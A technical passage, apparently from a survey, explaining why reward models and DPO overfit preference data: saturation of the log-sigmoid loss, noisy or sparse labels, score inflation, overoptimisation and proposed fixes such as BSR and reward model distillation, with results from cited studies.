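If similar pairs have conflicting labels, there may be no w that ranks every training pair correctly. The loss then usually reaches its minimum at finite scores, as it does for one pair when q is below 1. If some w does rank every pair correctly, the data are linearly separable, and multiplying that w by ever larger numbers drives every gap to infinity and the loss to zero.

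A training set with wrong labels can still be separable if it has enough features. If the vectors x are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, then whatever the labels are, some w fits them. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* to study separable training sets with noisy labels.

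The standard account of what gradient descent does on separable data comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They first show that training has no finite resting point. Let v be a vector that ranks every pair correctly, so that v · x is positive for each pair. The component of the gradient along v is then the sum over all pairs of −σ(−z) · (v · x). Every term is negative, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. With small enough steps, gradient descent must therefore push the length of w to infinity. Their main theorem describes how:

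w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1, and for almost every dataset the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The direction of ŵ is called the maximum-margin direction. Among vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest gap in the training set as large as possible. So the direction of w converges to the direction of ŵ, while the length of w grows as the logarithm of time.

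Saturation explains why the smallest gaps determine the direction of w. If one pair has a gap of 1 and another a gap of 2, the slope is 2.3 times as large for the first pair. If w becomes five times longer, the gaps are 5 and 10 and the ratio is 147, so in the end only the pairs with the smallest gaps influence training.

The theorem has limits that matter for language models. The direction converges very slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Adam can settle on a different direction, as it did in one of Soudry and colleagues' examples. The theorem covers only special cases of deep networks, such as training a single layer. Despite these limits, the loss still has no minimum once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, because enlarging the weights of its score layer always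 lowers the loss, whatever the optimiser.

### Better accuracy with a worse loss

Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on the direction of w, while the loss also depends on its length. Suppose that early in training a model ranks 80 of 100 held-out pairs correctly and every score gap has size 1. The average loss is 0.51. Later the model ranks 85 correctly, but the gaps have grown to 6. A correctly ranked pair now has a loss of 0.002 and a misranked pair a loss of 6.002, so the average loss has risen to 0.90 even though the model ranks more pairs correctly.

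Soudry and colleagues prove that the held-out loss eventually grows as log t if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one held-out example. They illustrate this with a convolutional network that sorts photographs from the CIFAR-10 benchmark into ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise developers to use the error rate rather than the loss to decide when to stop training.

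That advice suits a classifier that only has to pick a class. But the size of a reward model's scores matters when they are used to train a language model, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Rescaling all the scores, as Gao and colleagues did, corrects inflated scores only if every gap between them is too large by the same factor.

The accuracy can also get worse, although one well-known result seems to rule this out. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, proved that after T steps on m examples the error rate on new examples is at most of order

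1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m),

up to logarithmic factors. Extra steps do no harm here, however many there are. But "separable" in this theorem applies to the whole population and not just to the training set. A single direction must correctly classify every example that could ever occur, with a gap of at least γ when w has length 1. The theorem also concerns the error rate and not the loss. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, make the same assumption and show that the test loss falls almost as fast as the error rate unless the number of steps is exponentially large. With noise-free labels, the logarithmic rise in the loss is a very late effect.

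Human preferences do not meet the assumption. If 80% of people prefer A, one label in five contradicts even a perfect score function, so the population is not separable, although the training set may be. Wu and colleagues analyse this combination for normally distributed features, labels from a logistic model (the same form as Bradley–Terry), and at least as many features as examples. They prove that without early stopping the test loss grows without bound and the calibration error never falls below a positive constant. With a well-chosen stopping point, the loss and the predicted probabilities approach their best possible values as the dataset grows.

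They also prove that, for a broad class of these problems, any model that fits all its training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the test loss and the test error both rose once the model fitted every label. The theorems give little guidance on when to stop training a real reward model, because they cover linear models and the ideal stopping point depends on the unknown true parameters. But they show that the reassuring result for separable populations fails once labels are noisy.

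### The three-armed bandit

The log-sigmoid loss works badly when some comparisons are much rarer than others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao demonstrate this with a three-armed bandit, a problem with three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1 and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0, so option 1 beats either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times and options 1 and 3 once.

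The thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 estimate their true gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.07. The single comparison between options 1 and 3 gives an infinite gap. It favours option 1, which is the right order, with probability 0.73. With probability 0.27 it favours option 3, whose score then rises without limit above the others. In that case, a policy that maximises the learned score will always choose option 3 and earn a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

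Zhu and colleagues turn this example into a theorem. For any dataset size n above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which a fraction 1/n of comparisons involve option 3. With probability at least 0.09, the fully trained model's loss on the whole population exceeds the best possible loss by more than any given constant. This bound holds because the dataset contains exactly one comparison with option 3 about 37% of the time, and the worse option wins that comparison in 27% of those cases, for a combined probability of 0.099.

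This figure understates how often the expected loss is infinite. A gap that is infinite in the right direction also makes the expected loss infinite, because option 3 wins 27% of new comparisons. This happens whenever the dataset has at least one comparison with option 3 and all of those comparisons have the same result, which is about 51% of the time. A gap in the wrong direction can also lead to overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues show that, again with probability at least 0.09, a policy that maximises the learned score loses the full reward of 1.

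Zhu and colleagues also simulated problems of this kind with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options. Standard training overfitted, and so did a more cautious method that lowers the scores of options that appear in few comparisons. They suggest this may be because the scores are unbounded, since a finite deduction cannot offset a score that grows forever. They ran only one random seed, so the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

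Reward models are less prone to extreme scores than option 3 suggests, even though most answers in a preference dataset also appear in very few pairs, because answers share features. Clear instructions, for example, occur in thousands of pairs, and some of those labels favour the less clear answer, which keeps the learned value of clarity finite. If oregano occurs in only one recipe pair, no other label contradicts its apparent value. A rare feature like this is the counterpart of option 3, and a large network can find one in almost any pair.

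### Mislabelled pairs late in training

Mislabelled pairs have little influence on training at the start and much more later. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and a model learns to rank all 1,000 by true quality with equal score gaps. At the start, the loss has a slope of size 0.5 on every pair, so the mislabelled pairs account for 10% of the total. When the gaps reach 2, the slopes are 0.12 for correctly labelled pairs and 0.88 for mislabelled pairs, which then account for 45% of the total. At a gap of 5, they account for 94%. The main way left to lower the training loss is then to memorise the mislabelled pairs.

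*Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) gives this explanation for why ordinary classifiers memorise wrong labels, and *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that even a linear model eventually memorises them. The same applies to reward models and DPO. In preference data, a label can contradict a correct ranking without being an annotator's mistake. When the true preference for one response is 0.8, a fifth of honest labels favour the other.

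Experiments with small networks confirm the two phases. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports on classifiers trained with 20% to 80% of their labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the networks predicted the true class for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest, and they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation visibly began.

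This order is not universal. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic tasks memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones in the first epochs, and a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits showed a similar order. The argument from slopes assumes that the model first learns a pattern that contradicts the wrong labels. Until then, a wrong label has no larger slope than a correct one.

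In language models, training concentrates on a minority of pairs within a few epochs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) applies Soudry and colleagues' theorem to DPO by treating the network as linear in its parameters near the starting point. Each pair's contribution to the total update is then proportional to its accumulated slope, the sum of σ(−z) over all training steps. Sasaki and Sato measured these sums on 1,000 pairs. After one epoch, the top tenth of the pairs accounted for 12% of the total for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, close to the 10% expected from an even distribution. These shares rose to 42% and 40% after two epochs, and to 52% and 44% after three. The much smaller GPT-2 models took about 1,000 epochs to reach 40% and 44%, though on a different dataset.

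Sasaki and Sato treat this concentration mainly as an advantage, because it may make models trained for different purposes easier to merge. It also allows label errors among the hardest pairs to have a large effect from the second epoch onwards. They did not check how many of those pairs had doubtful labels. A pair can also be hard because the distinction is subtle, in which case the extra weight is useful.

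### Saturation, the missing minimum or thin coverage?

Saturation slows the growth of the scores rather than causing it. If a straight line with the same initial slope replaced the log-sigmoid loss, the gap in the one-pair example would be 500 at t = 1,000 instead of 6.9. But saturation also does harm by reducing the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which gives contradicted labels a larger share of the total weight. With a straight-line loss, the wrong labels' share would stay at 10% throughout.

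A loss with a finite target removes the infinite gaps, but it does not correct a wrong label. In the bandit with the squared loss (z − 1)², suppose the single comparison favoured option 3. The best gap between options 1 and 2 is then 2 · 0.73 − 1 = 0.46, and option 3 scores 1 above option 1, so the wrong option still ranks highest. Finite scores do help when a KL penalty applies. With β = 1 and a reference model that chooses evenly among the three options, the best policy picks option 3 with probability 0.62, whereas it would always pick option 3 if that option's score were infinite.

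Better coverage addresses both the size and the direction of the error. With enough labels on each comparison, some disagree, so the minimum becomes finite and approaches the true gap. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for DPO in an idealised setting where the preference probabilities are known. It shows that there is exactly one optimal policy if the sampling of answers covers every option. It can take many labels before any disagree, however. At a true preference of 0.95, twenty labels all agree 36% of the time. If the better answer always wins, the labels never disagree, and the infinite gap is a correct estimate rather than overfitting, although it still overrides DPO's reference model.

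The overfitting therefore needs both a loss without a finite minimum and comparisons with so few labels that the labels agree by chance. Zhu and colleagues likewise blame the "inadequacy of the cross-entropy loss for long-tailed preference datasets", cross-entropy being another name for the log-sigmoid loss. Their proposed remedy, softening the labels during training, changes the loss but not the number of labels per comparison.

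Wills and colleagues' learning theory of DPO, published in October 2026, is consistent with this diagnosis but does not test it. They divide DPO's excess loss into three parts. The first arises when the preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, if A beats B and B beats C, each by a true gap of 1, then A should beat C by a gap of 2. If people prefer A to C by a gap of only 1, no scores can fit all three preferences, and more data or a larger network cannot remove the error. The second part comes from a network too small to represent the right scores, and the third from having a finite number of labels.

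Overfitting belongs to this last part, and their guarantee for it requires clipping every score to a range from −B to B. One term of the bound is

2 · log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/α) / (2n)),

where n is the number of labelled pairs and α the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 pairs and α = 0.05, this term is 0.06 for B = 1, 0.27 for B = 5 and 1.09 for B = 20. The last value already exceeds 0.693, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The main analysis also excludes preferences that are completely certain. Ordinary DPO has no such clipping, so the guarantee does not cover it. An upper bound of this kind cannot show that unclipped training actually overfits, only that the proof needs a limit on the scores that the log-sigmoid loss does not provide.

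## What happens when a reward model is trained for several epochs?

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch, a habit that goes back to OpenAI's early work on human feedback. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used one pass over the comparisons to train reward models that judge summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that a reward model overfitted even within a single pass when the researchers split rankings of answers into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

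The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs trains on each answer eight times. The labels are also partly redundant, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Specifying one of the 362,880 possible orders of nine answers takes 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits.

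Ouyang and colleagues instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and averaged their losses. The model then processes each answer once per epoch and learns from all of its comparisons in one update, so nine answers need 9 runs through the network instead of 72. With this change, the model no longer overfit during the first epoch, and its validation accuracy and loss improved. Training for further epochs still caused overfitting.

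Grouping the pairs stops answers from recurring within an epoch. It also reduces the number of updates, because a batch of 64 prompts can hold up to 2,304 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the first change, but fewer updates alone would have given the scores less time to grow.

Many of the labels were also debatable. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If their labels are independent draws from the same population, at least 16% of labels go against the majority view of which response is better. A reward model that fits every training label would then have learned thousands of preferences that most labellers disagree with.

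### Why one pass can be enough

Zhu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why so little training works. They analyse options that each have a separate score, with all scores equal at the start, and take one gradient step on the whole dataset. Every pair has the same slope at a gap of zero, so each win raises an option's score by a fixed amount and each loss lowers it by the same amount. After the step, the score gap between options A and B is proportional to

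(A's wins − A's losses) − (B's wins − B's losses).

In the three-armed bandit, suppose option 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with option 2 and loses its only comparison with option 3. The net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. A single step ranks option 1 first, as it should, whereas full training would put option 3 infinitely far ahead. A single step cannot give a large score to an option that appears in only one comparison. Likewise, in one pass over a preference dataset, clear instructions may collect thousands of net wins and oregano only one.

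The result is still a crude estimate. Options 2 and 3 are equally good but differ by 463 net wins, because net wins depend on how often an option appears as well as on its quality. The theorem also covers only one step, while an epoch of real training has hundreds. By the end of the epoch, the slopes of different pairs are no longer equal, so the calculation describes the start of training better than its end.

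### Worse rankings or only more confidence?

Growing score gaps can raise the held-out loss even while a model ranks answers more accurately. Validation loss was also misleading in another stage of InstructGPT's training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers for 16 epochs, although the validation loss got worse after the first. They continued because more epochs improved both the scores from the reward model and the ratings from people.

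Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test on reward models themselves. They used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset but replaced the human labels. A 6-billion-parameter reward model, fully trained on the same dataset, scored the two answers in each pair. The researchers then drew the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability for that score gap. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels. With the log-sigmoid loss, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs.

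Human preferences may contain cycles or other patterns that no set of scores can represent, but this design rules them out as the cause of the rising loss because the artificial labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The true score gap of every pair is also finite. So the rise must come from repeated training on a limited number of noisy labels, and a better model of human preferences would not have prevented it.

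On the HH data, extra epochs also made the reward model rank answers less accurately. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and report that accuracy did not drop significantly. Noisier labels on HH would explain the difference, since noise can worsen accuracy as well as loss, but the researchers did not compare the noise in the two datasets.

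Zhu and colleagues took each reward model at its lowest evaluation loss, before overfitting set in, and used it to train a 125-million-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. With the standard reward models, overoptimisation still appeared within a few thousand steps. The KL penalty in these runs was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the language model could move far from the answers on which the reward model was accurate. A stronger penalty might have delayed overoptimisation.

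The appendix of *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes a preference-based reward model for long-form question answering that was trained for 30 epochs on 2,835 examples. The developers kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on pairs, which may have come from an early epoch, so this example doesn't show that 30 epochs are harmless. Selecting by accuracy, unlike selecting by loss, also doesn't penalise inflated scores.

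### The number of labels and their noise

Extra epochs are tempting because preference labels are scarce. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N unrelated scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can be trained with fewer because it computes scores from features that many answers share.

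Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of labels n grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−k/(k + d)),

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation of an answer and k measures how smooth and regular the true preferences are. If k equals d, ten times as many labels shrink the bound by 68%. If k is a tenth of d, they shrink it by only 19%. Representations in language models have thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is weak unless preferences are extremely smooth. Like Wills and colleagues' guarantee, it also depends on a cap, here on how much any single prediction can add to the error.

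More labels per pair can compensate for noise, but the number needed rises steeply with the noise rate. If 20% of labels are wrong, the majority of five labels on the same pair is wrong 6% of the time. If 40% are wrong, the majority is still wrong 32% of the time, only a little better than a single label. Training for more epochs on the same five labels doesn't change these error rates.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues vary the data on a large scale. They cover six base language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling answers, six noise levels, four amounts of labelled data, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. All combinations together make 12,960 runs. A central comparison is between the usual pairwise training and an ordinary classifier that sees one answer at a time and predicts whether it won. The classifier's output before the sigmoid serves as the score, so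 a preference pair has the loss

−log σ(s(c)) − log σ(−s(r)).

Sun and colleagues conclude that the classifier is an effective alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true score selects the same best answer. This is correct for best-of-n sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

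When each answer appears in only one comparison, no finite scores minimize either the classifier's loss or the pairwise loss. The classifier's loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately, while the pairwise loss does not change their average score.

### Where in the network the gaps grow

The score gap is the product of three quantities:

z = ‖w‖ · ‖h(c) − h(r)‖ · cos ψ.

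Here ψ is the angle between the score layer's weights w and the difference between the two answers' representations. Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes growth in w, but in the reward models studied in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), w had a length of about 1 both before and after training. The distance between the representations grew instead. It also varied more from pair to pair, with a minority of pairs reaching very large distances.

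Hong and colleagues attribute the stability of w to its small gradient, which has size σ(−z) · ‖h(c) − h(r)‖. Early in training, the distance ‖h(c) − h(r)‖ is small because a language model's representations lie close together. Later, σ(−z) is small because the loss saturates.

The low learning rate may be a simpler reason. With 51,200 training pairs in batches of 128, each epoch has 400 steps. If the optimizer was Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, a rate of 0.000003 allows a shift of about 0.001 per epoch. A typical weight in w starts at a size of about 0.02, so the length of w could hardly change. The same limit applies to each weight in the other layers, but small changes in many layers add up.

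Hong and colleagues attribute over-optimisation mainly to the uneven lengths of the representations. They use the term for a reward model that keeps improving on familiar data but stagnates or gets worse on new prompts or on answers from new sources. To test this, they took answers by 17 language models from the UltraFeedback dataset and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true preferences. They tested the trained reward models on new prompts, on answers by four other language models, and on both together.

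Their comparison of loss functions gives this diagnosis mixed support. Adding the classifier's two terms to the log-sigmoid loss, which pushes scores apart harder, lowered the results for all four base models on every test set. That fits the diagnosis, but losses that limit the growth should then help, and they did so only sometimes. A hinge loss, which stops pushing at a fixed gap, beat the standard loss in 5 of 12 comparisons on new prompts or new answers. Another loss divides the score gap by √(s(c)² + s(r)²), which prevents the predicted probability from exceeding 0.80. It did worse than the standard loss in every comparison, so the size of a score seems to carry useful information.

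### A penalty on the average score

Hong and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which adds a penalty to the standard loss:

loss = log-sigmoid loss + λ · (average score in the batch)².

The average includes the scores of both chosen and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-sigmoid loss depends only on score gaps, so it does not constrain the average score, which BSR keeps near zero.

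The penalty does not limit the gaps between chosen and rejected scores. If the chosen answer in every pair scores 50 and the rejected one −50, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty restrains extreme scores, and they give its slope with respect to an answer's score as that score divided by the number of pairs in the batch. But differentiating the formula gives the batch's average score divided by the number of pairs, which is the same for every answer. The slope they state belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would restrain extreme scores.

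What BSR can restrain is variation between pairs in their average score. Let a be the average of the two scores in a pair. For random batches of B independent pairs, the expected penalty is

λ · ((mean of a)² + (variance of a) / B).

A prompt whose answers all receive high scores adds to the variance. But with B = 128 and λ = 0.001, the variance has a weight of only 0.000008, so the direct effect of BSR is mostly to centre the scores. The lengths of the representations also became more uniform with BSR, but the formula does not explain why.

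The table shows how well the reward models ranked unfamiliar answers, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.70 means 85% of pairs are in the right order.

| Base model | New prompts, plain loss | New prompts, BSR | New answer sources, plain loss | New answer sources, BSR | Both new, plain loss | Both new, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
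| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

BSR did better in all twelve comparisons, but the largest gain, 0.024, corresponds to putting another 1.2% of pairs in the right order. The source of the answers matters much more. With the plain loss, Qwen2.5 3B put 85% of pairs in the right order on new prompts, but 79% when the answers also came from unfamiliar models.

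The small gain in ranking may still matter once a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score. Hong and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against the plain and BSR versions of the Qwen2.5 3B reward model. The language model's ArmoRM score stagnated in the second half of training with the plain version but kept rising with the BSR version.

They also tested reward models with 8 billion parameters on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. A pair is hard when the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and easy when the better answer does. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

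| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The improvement of more than 5% reported in the paper's abstract appears only on the hard pairs. Accuracy falls on the easier pairs, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. This pattern suggests that the models trained with BSR had a weaker preference for elaborate answers, which is useful but different from ranking better in general. Hong and colleagues justify this tradeoff by citing the benchmark's developers, who found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a reward model trains a language model.

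The last step of Hong and colleagues' experiment fits this reading. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model trained with the plain reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 8.4%. With BSR at λ = 0.001, the win rate was 9.0% and the average answer was 39% shorter. The 7% increase in the abstract is relative, equal to 0.6 percentage points. For the plain loss, they used a reward model released by another team, so training differences other than the penalty may have contributed to these results.

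A later comparison by Xie and colleagues found no benefit from BSR. Gemma 2B trained on the Unified-Feedback data averaged 72.23% accuracy on RewardBench with BSR and 72.25% with the plain loss. With BSR, accuracy was about one point higher on safety pairs, one point lower on reasoning pairs, and identical in the two chat categories. The test covers only one base model and one dataset, and it can't exclude gains as small as those Hong and colleagues measured, which were often below one percentage point. But it gives no sign that centring the scores fixes a major weakness of the standard loss.

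## What happens when a language model is trained directly on preferences?

Inflated scores in a reward model do no harm until developers use them to select or train on answers. In DPO, the scores come from the language model's own probabilities, so widening a score gap always changes what the model writes. The KL penalty, which DPO inherits through β, should keep these changes small. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that the penalty stops working when all the labels on a pair agree.

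### How unanimous labels cancel the pull of the reference model

Suppose answer A beats answer B with probability p. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true score gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The best policy for the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by the exponential of that gap divided by β, which is

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

| β | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
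| 10 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.58 | unbounded |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 99 | unbounded |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 1 million | about 10²⁰ | unbounded |

A larger β keeps the model closer to its reference as long as p is below 1, but at p = 1 the rejected answer gets a probability of zero, whatever β is. Tiny changes in p also have a large effect when p is near 1. An increase from 0.99 to 0.9933 multiplies the odds by the same factor as an increase from 0.5 to 0.6.

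When a pair has only one label, its observed p is always 1, even though true preferences are seldom certain. Azar and colleagues tested this with three options, comparing each pair once. One option won both of its comparisons, and after 18,000 training steps DPO chose it every time, at every β they tried. They warn that real data more often contains the opposite case, an option that never wins, and that DPO gives such an option a probability of zero even if it lost only once.

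These tests involved no language models. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to a dataset in which each answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. The DPO loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the probabilities of all rejected answers go to zero and the chosen answers keep any positive probability. A chosen answer can end up with a probability of one in a million, while nearly all the probability goes to text that nobody compared. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but does not change where training ends.

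Fisch and colleagues also worked out where the probability goes in a simple language model that ignores word order. Training on one pair moves probability from the chosen answer to a string that repeats the word whose count in the chosen answer most exceeds its count in the rejected one. If the chosen recipe differs from the rejected one mainly by mentioning oregano more often, the model becomes more likely to write "oregano" over and over. The chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar.

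### Does a separate reward model avoid the problem?

Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is more robust because its reward models are underfitted. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require an infinite score gap, but in practice regularisation and limited training keep the gap finite, so β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. A score gap of 3, for example, multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 20 at β = 1 but by only 1.35 at β = 10. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection.

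Both Ouyang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues observed overfitting in reward models, which weakens this argument. A finite gap can also be too large for β to keep the model near its reference, and a DPO run that stops early has finite gaps too. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy whenever the loss has a minimum at finite scores. The two can therefore differ only when there is no such minimum, and then only in how far training lowers the loss.

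If developers train a separate reward model, they can stop its training early, regularise it or rescale its scores before it affects the language model. Fisch and colleagues use a separate reward model in a method they call reward model distillation. They first train the reward model, then train the language model with a squared loss so that βΔ matches the reward model's score gap on each pair, which gives every pair a finite target.

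Reward model distillation was tested on TL;DR with training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary was preferred ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. Distillation did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, especially with an added penalty for diverging from the reference model. It still depends on the quality of the reward model, so one version trains several reward models on subsets with different length biases and optimises against the least favourable one.

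### Falling quality within the first epoch

The main study of overoptimisation in direct methods is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR for one epoch, using DPO, SLiC (the hinge loss) and IPO (the squared loss), each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

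As the models moved further from their reference, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint often reached their best result after a quarter of the epoch and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. The win rates fitted the curve d(a − b · log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had used this curve for reinforcement learning. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not single out this formula.

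The decline begins a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain it. The lack of a finite minimum in DPO's loss cannot fully explain it either, because SLiC overoptimised about as much as DPO even though its hinge loss has no gradient beyond a gap of 1. IPO was less prone to the problem but still overoptimised. Accuracy on preference pairs did not help predict the decline, because among models of the same size it had no discernible relationship with the win rate under any of the three losses.

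Rafailov and colleagues argue that the data leaves the model's behaviour largely undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons, one won by A and the other by B, and a third answer, C, never appears. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, the DPO loss is at its minimum whether the model splits its probability evenly between A and B or puts nearly all of it on C, as long as A and B remain equally likely. Any other loss that depends only on the log-ratio gap is also equal in these two cases. In a small experiment with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences that did not appear in the data.

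The probability of chosen answers often falls during DPO, and this is not always a bad sign. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble its own output, and any movement away from the reference tends to make them less likely. In the TL;DR runs, win rates improved at first even as the chosen answers lost probability, and declined only later. But *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper on agents that use software tools, found this probability more informative. Across 16 DPO settings, whether chosen answers stayed more likely than under the reference model was a better guide to a checkpoint's quality than the gap or the accuracy. A chosen answer there is a correct course of action, so making it less likely may do more direct harm.

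Longer training adds ordinary overfitting. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) used DPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2 with 20% of the labels flipped. Between epochs 4 and 8, training loss fell from 0.328 to 0.114, but loss on clean test pairs rose from 0.682 to 0.734, worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing. Test accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the answers themselves. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The table includes χPO, from earlier work, and their own SquaredPO, two variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with other measures of distance.

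| Epochs | DPO win rate (%) | χPO win rate (%) | SquaredPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch of DPO training, 99.63% continued to fall in probability in each of the next three epochs. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%.

Despite its name, SquaredPO keeps the log-sigmoid loss but changes the score from β · log t to β · (log t)/t, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). At the β of 0.01 used here, a rejected answer that becomes a hundred times less likely adds 4.6 to the score gap, enough to shrink the gradient to about 1% of its maximum. DPO would need to lower the answer's log-probability by 460 for the same effect. SquaredPO therefore saturates much earlier, which probably helps protect the model. In this test, it prevented damage more than it improved the summaries,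 since it never did much better than the starting model.

A model can also learn to rank pairs by features unrelated to quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one language model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Ranking accuracy during training differed by about 27% between these datasets and a more varied mixture, without a matching gain in performance, probably because the model had learned to recognise which generator wrote an answer.

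### How the rejected answer can stop learning on the chosen one

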